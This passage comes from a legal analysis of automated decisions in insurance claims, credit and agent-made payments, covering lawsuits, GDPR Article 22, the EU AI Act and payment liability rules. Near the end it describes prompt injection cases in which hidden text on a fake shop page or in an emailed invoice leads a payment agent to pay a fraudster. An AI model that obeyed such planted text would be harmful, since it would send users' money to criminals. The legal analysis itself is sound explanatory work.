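The figure comes from the plaintiffs' allegations about appeals, not from a test of the program. They allege that more than 90% of refused claims, and more than 80% of refusals to authorise care in advance, are reversed when patients appeal. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) disputes both figures and argues that one appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market.

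Even if the figures are right, they cover only the people who appealed. The health policy organisation KFF found that patients in Medicare Advantage plans appealed about 12% of prior authorisation refusals in 2023, and that about 82% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. For every 1,000 refusals, that is roughly 117 appeals and 96 reversals. Nobody reviewed the other 883, so the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from about 10%, if all 883 were correct, to about 98%, if none were.

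The true share could lie anywhere in between, because appeals are not a random sample. Families probably appeal when the refusal is plainly wrong or their doctor supports them, so the reversal rate would overstate the share of all refusals that were wrong. But some patients are too ill or too confused to appeal, and their refusals may be just as wrong. Some claims are also approved on appeal because of new evidence or, if the allegations are true, because the insurer would rather pay than go before a judge.

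The figure also leaves out forecasts that led to no refusal, which an error rate for nH Predict would have to count, and it doesn't compare each forecast with the care the patient needed. A high reversal rate is better evidence about the insurer than about the model. A company that keeps losing appeals has reason to suspect that something is wrong with its refusals, and under a test like Wisconsin's that knowledge could be decisive.

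### What UnitedHealth had to hand over

UnitedHealth wanted the court to begin with one narrow question: whether it had used nH Predict in place of medical directors for the named plaintiffs' own stays. If the answer was no, it could have asked the court to end the case without opening its wider records. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused. Her *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated 9 March, required the company to produce, among other things:

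- its policies and training for claims from skilled nursing facilities since January 2017, more than two years before it began using nH Predict;
- all documents discussing or analysing the program, including its development goals and whether the company designed it to supplant doctors' decisions;
- documents on the savings it expected when it bought naviHealth;
- records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on such care;
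- the files of its internal AI review board; and
- contact details for the medical directors and coordinators involved in ending cover for 300 members of the proposed class.

Elkins did not order UnitedHealth to produce the source code, or the data, rules and medical guidelines behind the program. She found them not relevant because the contract claims depend on who made the decisions, and the code would not show that. She also turned down requests for company-wide financial data and internal investigations. Where a claim does depend on the code, trade secrecy can be a further obstacle to obtaining it.

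The older records matter because they allow a comparison. Elkins cited a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it adopted nH Predict, from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. This rise is circumstantial evidence at best, because the pandemic and other policy changes fell in the same years. Documents that tell staff how closely to follow the forecast would be much stronger evidence.

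National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) argues that the ruling's principles apply widely to other kinds of insurance. That is plausible, and a homeowner whose insurer refused her leaking-pipe claim might get even more discovery, because Medicare law would not displace her bad-faith claims and the quality of the software itself could therefore be relevant.

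UnitedHealth had 21 days to comply and got more than one extension. Hilton reports that it had produced over 60,000 pages by April. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The court expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may have moved, because in September Elkins extended an earlier deadline for expert evidence and told the parties to propose a new timetable.

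### The same forecast at Humana

UnitedHealth's competitor Humana faces a similar lawsuit in Kentucky over the same program, nH Predict. JoAnne Barrows, who was 86, broke her leg in 2021. According to the complaint, her doctor told her to put no weight on it for six weeks, and Humana ended her cover after about two weeks. Humana's *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025) responds to an allegation that the company uses nH Predict "in place of real doctors". Humana has said publicly that a human stays involved whenever it uses such tools.

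Georgetown Law's litigation tracker lists claims against Humana for breach of contract, breach of the implied covenant, unjust enrichment and bad faith. In August 2025 the judge ruled on Humana's motion to dismiss, and Humana filed its answer four weeks later, so at least part of the case survived. The case was still in progress in July 2026.

UnitedHealth, the defendant in *Lokken*, owns the company that developed nH Predict, whereas that company was an outside vendor for Humana, the defendant in *Barrows*. This difference does not affect a patient's contract claim, because Humana made the promises in its own plan and must keep them, whoever supplied the forecast.

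### Signing refusals in batches at Cigna

Cigna's program, PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), is much simpler. It checks whether the treatment on a bill is one that Cigna accepts for the patient's diagnosis. If it isn't, the claim goes into a batch of refusals for one of Cigna's doctors to sign. One former Cigna doctor told Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), "We literally click and submit." Their article, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, reported that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

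Patients sued in California in *Kisting-Leung v Cigna*. In their part of the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they allege that doctors used PxDx to refuse thousands of claims at once "without meaningful medical review". In a statement quoted in Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, Cigna called the lawsuit baseless and said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx. It has also pointed out that the check takes place after treatment. A refusal therefore leaves the patient with a bill, whereas Lokken lost cover for care he was still receiving.

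Some of the plaintiffs could not show that the program had affected them. In March 2025, after Cigna filed an affidavit from one of its doctors, Judge Dale Drozd accepted that three of them lacked standing to complain about PxDx, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. A refusal letter need not mention that software was used, so a patient may have to sue to find out.

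The case continued after the court's docket recorded an "order of dismissal" on 13 August 2026. The *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026) removed only that plaintiff and expressly preserved the claims of the other two, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch, and of the proposed class. It mentions no settlement. Twelve days later both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which records that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages. They proposed that the plaintiffs file their argument for class certification by 29 October. A parallel class action over PxDx, *Snyder v Cigna*, is under way in Connecticut and shares its witnesses with the California case.

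### Laws that require a human decision

State legislators have responded by regulating who may make coverage decisions. California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. Under the Act, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional, not software, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Any software the insurer uses in the process must not rely solely on data about groups of patients. Becker's, in *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*, describes the Act more narrowly, as a ban on coverage decisions based solely on algorithms.

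Other states have drawn the line in different places:

- **Texas**, since September 2025, bars the reviewers who decide on medical necessity from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly".
- **Nebraska**, since January 2026, bars insurers from using AI as the sole basis for such a refusal.
- **Arizona**, since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each refusal individually and to exercise independent medical judgment.

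The differences between state laws matter when software recommends refusing a claim and a doctor agrees. Nebraska's law would probably allow the refusal if the doctor had her own reason for it. In Texas, the patient could argue that the software had partly made the decision.

These laws also cover fewer people than their titles suggest. On Tunheim's reasoning, federal standards would override most of SB 1120 for Medicare Advantage patients such as Lokken. Federal law also exempts many large employers' health plans from state insurance law. Because the Acts concern medical necessity, they don't apply to a homeowner's claim for a leaking pipe.

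### Rules that require governance

The NAIC took a broader and looser approach in its model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, adopted in December 2023. About half the states have issued a version. The bulletin covers all kinds of insurance, including home insurance, and restates that decisions made with AI must comply with the same laws as any other decision, including those on unfair claims practices. The NAIC expects insurers to have a written programme for governing AI, make senior managers answerable to the board for it, test their systems and check their vendors. The controls should match the risk to consumers, and the extent of human involvement in the final decision is one factor in assessing that risk. An insurer may therefore let software refuse claims alone if its other controls are strong enough.

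The value of a bulletin like this depends on whether regulators can check compliance, so the NAIC has developed an evaluation tool, a set of questionnaires for examiners to send to insurers. The questions cover how much the insurer uses AI and for what, how it governs that use, what its high-risk systems do, and which data they rely on. States began piloting the tool in 2026. An insurer's answers could show that it has a policy on reviewing refusals, but an examiner would have to sample claim files to find out whether the insurer follows it.

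The EU has a similar approach. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national insurance supervisors, issued an opinion on AI governance in August 2025. It covers systems that the EU's AI Act neither bans nor treats as high-risk, so it applies to most claims handling but not to the pricing of life and health insurance. EIOPA interprets existing insurance law, which requires insurers to have sound governance and treat customers fairly. It expects insurers to keep records, be able to explain outcomes, and provide human oversight in proportion to the risk. Insurers remain responsible for systems they buy from others. The opinion addresses supervisors and does not give policyholders grounds to sue. It also does not require a person to approve each refusal of a claim.

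### The UK looks at the result

The UK's rules focus on how an insurer treats the claim. Under rule 8.1.1 of the FCA's insurance conduct rules, an insurer must handle claims promptly and fairly and must not reject them unreasonably. A consumer can sue for loss caused by a breach. The Insurance Act 2015 also makes it a term of every insurance contract that the insurer will pay valid claims within a reasonable time. A policyholder can recover damages if it does not.

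If the homeowner in the leaking-pipe case complains to the Financial Ombudsman Service about the refusal, the ombudsman will consider the photographs, the plumber's invoice and the policy, and decide what is fair and reasonable. Because the insurer is relying on an exclusion for gradual damage, it will generally have to show that the exclusion applies. As in a lawsuit on the policy, the outcome depends on how the pipe leaked, so if the exclusion applies, the fact that no human reviewed her claim will probably not help her.

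For a single claim, this is simpler than the American approach and harder for an insurer to avoid by rewording its policy. But it depends on the policyholder complaining. The 2015 Act also protects an insurer that has reasonable grounds for disputing a claim, which does not break the payment term merely by withholding payment while the dispute continues. The insurer could rely on grounds that a lawyer found in the file months after the software refused the claim, although the Act lets a court consider how the insurer handled the claim.

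### Does a signature given in seconds count?

A Cigna doctor signed each refusal. Whether the signature counts as sufficient approval depends on what the particular rule requires the human to do. The results below assume that the doctor signed without opening the file.

| Rule | What it requires | Nobody looks at the refusal | A doctor signs it in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy promise like UnitedHealth's | Clinicians make the decision | Breach | Unsettled; depends on what "make decisions" means |
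| Good faith (California, Wisconsin) | A reasonable basis and a proper investigation | Breach likely if the file supported the claim | The same, and the speed is evidence against the insurer |
| Medicare rules | Professional review based on the patient's own records | Breach | Probably a breach |
| SB 1120 | A professional considers the patient's history and the provider's advice | Breach | Breach |
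| Texas statute | Software makes no part of an adverse decision | Breach | Probably a breach |
| NAIC bulletin and EIOPA opinion | Controls in proportion to the risk | Acceptable if other controls are strong | A weak control, and misleading if the insurer reports it as review |
| UK claims rules | Fair handling and no unreasonable rejection | No breach in itself | No breach in itself |

There is a reasonable case for letting doctors sign refusals quickly. Some refusals follow mechanically from the policy, such as when the plan excludes a treatment for everyone, and having a doctor read the whole file adds cost without changing the result. If the law required a full review of every mismatched billing code, premiums would rise and valid claims might take longer to pay.

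But that argument does not apply to medical necessity, which depends on facts about the patient that a billing code leaves out. A doctor cannot consider a medical history in 1.2 seconds. If an insurer thinks certain refusals need no medical judgment, it can say so and let software make them where the law allows. A doctor's signature without medical judgment is worse than no signature, because it leads the patient and the regulator to believe that a safeguard exists.

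The time spent on a file is also an incomplete measure of review. A medical director might spend half an hour on a claim and still follow the forecast because her pay or job depends on doing so. She would have reviewed the claim by any ordinary definition, but UnitedHealth's alleged 1% target would have largely determined the outcome. Arizona's requirement of independent judgment addresses this directly. To enforce it, a regulator would need, beyond the log of when she opened the file, the kind of evidence Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce about how the company trained, paid and disciplined the people who signed.

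## Rights to an explanation and to human review of automated decisions

Suppose a nurse in Lyon applies online for a €12,000 car loan and the bank's software agent refuses her within seconds. Data protection and credit laws regulate how the bank reaches its decision. They give her a right to an explanation and, in Europe, often a right to have a person review her application. She has these rights even though the bank has no contract with her, is not her fiduciary, and does not have to lend to her. If the bank ignores them, it breaks the law, even if a careful loan officer would also have refused her.

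### Article 22, element by element

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions about people. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply.

1. **There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court reads it broadly enough to include a calculated credit score.
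2. **The decision must be "based solely on automated processing".** A token human role does not change this. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the result, so the 1.2-second signatures at Cigna would hardly have counted.
3. **The decision must have a legal effect on the person or affect her similarly significantly.** The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

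The refusal of the nurse's application meets all three. If she had applied through a limited company, the company would have had no such right, because the GDPR protects only people.

The Court treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the nurse invokes it, although the article is worded as a right. The bank therefore needs an exception before its agent decides anyone's application. An exception applies if the decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. In each case, she must be able to give her side, contest the decision and have a person at the bank intervene. Stricter limits apply if the agent uses sensitive data, such as data about her health or ethnic origin.

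Banks would most like to use the contract exception, but it is doubtful that automation is "necessary" when a loan officer could decide instead. The Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's 2025 proposal to simplify EU digital law, would resolve this doubt in the banks' favour. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal of a broader restructuring of Article 22 from an early draft by the Council of the EU, which represents the member states. But the Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would still let a bank automate a decision that a human could have taken. The Council announced an agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026), but it still had to negotiate the final law with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

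The GDPR makes attribution fairly simple because its duties fall on the *controller*, the company that decides why and how to use personal data. The bank is the controller when its agent processes the nurse's application, whether or not the agent followed instructions. A data protection authority can fine the bank up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

To get compensation, the nurse must prove a breach, damage (which can include distress) and a causal link between them. The bank then avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. Causation is her main difficulty because a person might have made the same decision. The patients in *Lokken* may face the same difficulty.

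### When a credit score is the decision

The applicant in *OQ v Land Hessen* was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her credit score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and would not disclose the factors or their weights. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

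The Court rejected SCHUFA's argument that it had decided nothing. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The Court held that because lenders relied so heavily on the score, producing it was itself an automated decision. If SCHUFA's argument had succeeded, the applicant could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not have given her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

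Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply with Article 22 therefore falls on the scoring agency as well as the lender. SCHUFA then needed its own exception under Article 22. The Court left it to the German court to decide whether Germany's law on scoring provided one, and noted that the German court had serious doubts.

The ruling makes it harder for lenders to avoid Article 22 by putting a loan officer at the end of the process. If the officer follows the score almost every time, the score itself still counts as an automated decision. But the Court set no threshold, so it is unclear whether the same applies when the officer follows the score in, say, 70% of cases.

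The law is also less clear when the bank's own agent recommends a refusal and an employee approves it. The Court was partly concerned about a gap between two companies, whereas here the bank has all the information. Even so, the Court's broad reading of "decision" probably covers the agent's recommendation.

### What the explanation must contain

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked why, the agency said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". But the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

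An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had not given CK a sufficient explanation. The ruling became final, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing it considered the existing explanation sufficient. CK challenged this, and the case went to the Court of Justice of the EU, which decided it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), more than five years after the Austrian ruling in her favour.

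The Court held that the GDPR gives her "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that a company could explain how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the bank might tell the nurse that it would have approved her loan if she had earned €300 more a month.

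An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers. She could have used these to check whether the explanation was true. The explanation the Court requires is easier to understand, but a customer has little means of checking it.

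The company cannot refuse to explain merely by citing trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian law that generally gave business secrets priority over the customer's right to this information.

The word "actually" makes the requirement difficult for a bank that uses an autonomous agent, because a language model's stated reasons may not accurately describe what it does, as in the shop-pricing experiment. The bank could rerun the nurse's application with a higher income to see whether the result changes, but one rerun is weak evidence if the agent is non-deterministic. The Court held that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining, so a bank that cannot find out why its agent refuses people has a strong legal reason not to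 let the agent refuse them.

### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The GDPR applies to any use of personal data. The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

The provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what software recommends. The deployer has duties of its own. Besides keeping logs, it must:

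- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- tell people that it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them; and
- assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using the system.

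These duties have not yet taken effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for credit and insurance systems. Even then, the Act will cover a system that was on the market or in use before that date only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that installs a credit model in November 2027 and never changes it may never have to comply. This exemption is less likely to help a bank that keeps replacing the language model inside its agent, although the bank could dispute whether each change was significant.

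Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It is wider than Article 22 because it also covers decisions that a person makes based on the system's output. The 2026 amendments did not postpone Article 86, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems do not apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that nobody can use the right before then.

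Under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, a consumer can ask for an explanation and a human review whenever a lender's credit assessment involves automated processing of their data. The decision does not have to be based solely on that processing, so the bank still has this duty if a loan officer signs the refusal.

### The UK's looser rule

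The UK kept Article 22 after Brexit, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the old rule generally banned solely automated decisions, with narrow exceptions, whereas the new one is more permissive and depends on safeguards. The new rule applies from 5 February 2026 and is not retroactive.

If the nurse lived in Leeds, her bank could therefore let an agent decide her application without getting her explicit consent or showing that automation was necessary. It would still have to tell her about the decision, let her respond to and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asked. Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026) notes that the permissive approach does not apply to decisions involving sensitive data.

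Refused applicants can ask for a human to review the decision in both France and Britain, so the practical difference is smaller than it sounds. But before automating the decision, a French bank has to establish that the law allows it, while a British bank mainly has to have its safeguards ready. The British bank breaks the law if it doesn't put those safeguards into practice.

The UK Act is more explicit than the GDPR about token human review. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can specify in regulations which kinds of involvement count as meaningful, and could either stop banks from relying on token review or accept quite light forms of review. The UK's data protection regulator opened a consultation on its guidance in March 2026.

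### Reasons for refusal in the US

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending and requires lenders to explain refusals. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application. If the lender refuses the loan, this *adverse-action notice* must either state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender cannot simply say that she failed to reach the required score.

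The duty to give reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies whether a person or an agent made the decision, so a lender cannot avoid it by adding a nominal reviewer. An applicant can enforce her right to a notice without proving discrimination, and she can sue for actual damages and for punitive damages of up to $10,000. But the Act gives her no right to human review, and the reasons can be very brief. "Length of employment" may be enough, because the lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against her. The Court of Justice of the European Union expects a European lender to explain more.

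The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a lender cannot use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that a lender cannot pick the closest reason from the CFPB's sample form if the real reason is different.

Under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 and said it would rely less on guidance. This change makes federal enforcement less likely, but lenders must still give specific reasons because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted. Applicants and state authorities can still bring cases.

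### The Earnest settlement

Massachusetts brought such a case against Earnest Operations, a student loan company. The state's Attorney General alleged in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) that Earnest failed to reduce the risk that its AI underwriting models would harm non-white and non-citizen applicants. According to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025), Earnest used the models to decide who was eligible for loans, on what terms and at what price.

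The state objected to two features in particular. One was a variable for the average default rate at the applicant's college. Applicants with the same income and payment history could get different results if their colleges had different default rates, and the state alleged that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The other was a set of "knockout rules" that rejected some applicants early in a three-stage process (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). Until 2023, one rule automatically refused applicants who did not have at least a green card, the US permit for permanent residence.

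Somebody at Earnest must have chosen the knockout rules, but the college variable is closer to the problem with agents, because a model can learn to disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. The state relied partly on *disparate impact*, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, so it did not have to prove intent. President Trump had told federal agencies in April 2025 to give such cases low priority, which leaves more of them to the states.

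Earnest paid $2.5 million and agreed to set up a detailed governance structure for its models. National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI Based Fair Lending Violations* reports allegations that staff overrode the models without proper oversight. Letting employees override a model can therefore introduce unfairness as well as remove it.

### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It covers automated technology that processes personal data and that a business uses to "materially influence" important decisions, including lending and insurance decisions, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026).

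Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that Colorado dropped many of the original law's procedural duties, including impact assessments. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the remaining requirements as focused on transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review. An applicant in Denver would therefore gain human review, which federal credit law does not offer. The "materially influence" test also covers more decisions than Article 22, because software can influence a decision that a person makes.

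Colorado's replacement for its AI Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's attorney general must adopt rules on its disclosure requirements by the same date, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI was pending in May and could delay the law.

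### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

A right to human review offers little protection if the reviewer simply agrees with the software. In the most relevant experiment, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. The professionals were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

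Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong automated suggestions. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% when the suggestion was correct to 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, it fell from 80% to 20%.

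Software can also change what reviewers care about. Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2021) ran an experiment with 2,140 members of the public, some of whom decided on applications for government home-improvement loans. Seeing a computer's risk assessment made these participants more cautious, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. A bank might welcome such caution, but applicants would lose loans that the same reviewers would otherwise have approved.

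Other studies are more favourable to human review. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three Dutch experiments with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group civil servants. They found no sign that people follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert who gives the same advice. This suggests that the problem is that people defer to advice in general, and a bank would not solve it by having a senior colleague make the recommendation instead.

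Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied real decisions at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a fault had made the software display some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. Unlike most participants in experiments, they had other information, including what the caller had told them.

These results suggest that reviewers correct software when they have information it lacks, and often defer to it when they see only the same file and its recommendation. This makes the nurse's right to give her side important. If the agent counted a missed payment that was her bank's mistake, a reviewer who reads only the file will probably confirm the refusal, but one who hears from her has a reason to change it. None of these studies tested reviewers who had heard from the person refused.

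A bank can test its reviewers by putting errors into a sample of files and counting how many the reviewers find. If they miss most of the errors, the bank will struggle to show that their involvement is meaningful, and the test will have created evidence against it. Banks may therefore avoid running the test unless a regulator requires it.

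## Who bears the loss when a customer's own agent makes a payment

A bank's customer can also choose her own agent to make payments from her account. If it pays too much, or pays a fraudster, she will usually ask her bank for the money, because the bank is easy to find and can afford it. Payment law entitles her to a refund mainly when she did not authorise the payment. Legislators had in mind payments that customers approved and payments that thieves made without permission, and a payment by an agent that misuses its permission to spend fits neither description well.

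Suppose a customer tells her agent to buy kitchen chairs for up to $300, and $900 leaves her bank account. There are three possible causes:

- **Misreading.** The agent took $300 as the limit for each chair and bought three.
- **Deception.** A fake furniture shop had hidden text on its page saying that the user had approved $900, and the agent paid the fraudster who ran it.
- **Theft.** A hacker stole her bank login from the company that runs the agent, logged in himself and took $900.

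In Britain and the EU, the figures are the same in pounds and euros.

### The American exception for people you let in

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and the rule that implements it, Regulation E, cover transfers and debit card payments from consumers' accounts. A transfer is *unauthorised* if a person other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The bank must prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

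The customer's share of an unauthorised loss depends on how quickly she reports it. If a thief has her card or login, she bears at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of finding out, and at most $500 if she takes longer. If she fails to report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, she bears, without limit, any later losses that a timely report would have prevented. Carelessness does not raise these limits. Under the official commentary, even a customer who writes her PIN on her card keeps the protection.

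The protection has a large exception, however. A transfer does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave the card, code or login to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank that this person's transfers were no longer authorised. Under the commentary, for example, she is fully liable for transfers made by a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority she gave them.

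The customer might object that the exception covers only a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation, and that her agent is neither. This is unlikely to help her. If the software is her instrument, she initiated the payment herself. If the company behind the software initiated it, that company is a "person" to whom she gave her login.

She therefore bears the whole $900 when the agent misunderstands her, including the $600 she never agreed to spend. The bank could also argue that she benefited, because she has three chairs.

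The theft is also fairly clear, but it falls in her favour. She never gave the hacker her login, so the transfer was unauthorised and she loses $50 if she reports it in time.

Liability for the deception is harder to determine. The customer can argue that the fraudster initiated the payment by manipulating her agent. The bank can answer that the agent had her login and sent the instruction. The bank's argument is probably stronger, because Regulation E already makes this distinction for human victims. A customer generally gets no refund if a fraudster tricks her into sending money, but she does get one if he tricks her into revealing her password and then sends the money himself. If the hidden text had made the agent reveal her password, she would probably have lost $50 instead of $900.

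Lawyers disagree about how much agents will cost banks. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) considers disputes between customers and banks "largely settled". A customer who hands over her credentials is liable for the resulting payments unless she had revoked access or the bank breached its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, also sees a gap in customer protection when agents are involved. But Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that agents could dramatically increase banks' liability. Both views can be correct, because banks may win most disputes over misread instructions but still pay for many more thefts if customers leave their logins with dozens of new companies.

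The answer also depends on how the agent paid. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) notes that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for a dispute. For credit cards, the Truth in Lending Act limits the customer's loss to $50 if whoever used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. She can also dispute a charge for goods she did not accept or never received, which would help her against the fake shop. The consumer rules do not cover business accounts.

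### What the customer consented to in Britain and the EU

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. Ashurst, a law firm, describes the same test in the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), from which the UK rules derive. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a British security think tank, points out that the payer can consent in advance and need not approve every transaction. An agent can therefore make authorised payments without its owner's involvement at the time.

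If the customer did not consent to a payment, her bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day. If a thief used her login, she bears at most £35 of the loss, or €50 in the EU. She bears the whole loss if she acted fraudulently, or if she failed to keep her login safe, either deliberately or through gross negligence. The bank's record that somebody used the correct login does not necessarily prove that she consented.

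A customer whose agent misreads her instructions has a better argument than she would in the United States. She consented to spending £300, so on a literal reading she never consented to a payment of £900 and can recover all of it, though she would probably have to return the chairs. The bank would reply that she had agreed to give consent by using her login, that the agent used it, and that nobody told the bank about the limit. Neither the UK regulations nor PSD2 settles who is right. RUSI distinguishes permission to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details from wider discretion to choose whom to pay, and finds the rules unclear on which of these a customer grants when she sets up an agent. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, expects disputes to depend on whether the user authorised the payee, the amount and the timing, and whether anybody can prove it. A limit she set at the bank would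 therefore protect her much better than one she typed to the agent.

She has two other ways to get her money back. If she paid through the shop, for example by card, and her authorisation did not state an exact amount, she can claim a refund within eight weeks of a charge higher than she could reasonably have expected. The bank may argue that the authorisation did state an exact amount, because the agent confirmed £900 at the checkout. More simply, British and EU consumers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery and send the chairs back.

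Who bears the loss also depends on whether the company behind the customer's agent has a licence to initiate payments. If it does, she may use the agent without breaking her duty to protect her login, and the bank must refund an unauthorised payment before recovering the money from the company if it was at fault. If she gives her password to an unlicensed company against the bank's terms, the bank can argue that she broke that duty deliberately and must bear even a £900 payment made by a hacker. Ashurst asks whether providers of payment agents need such a licence. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) reports that participants thought nobody could assign responsibility properly without knowing which service and which company the rules cover.

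### When the fraudster deceives the software

In RUSI's example, a very small business lets an agent settle routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to use new bank details, and the agent pays him. The owner never saw the invoice or clicked on anything. The owner could argue that the payment was unauthorised, because permission to settle an invoice does not obviously include permission to follow instructions hidden in it.

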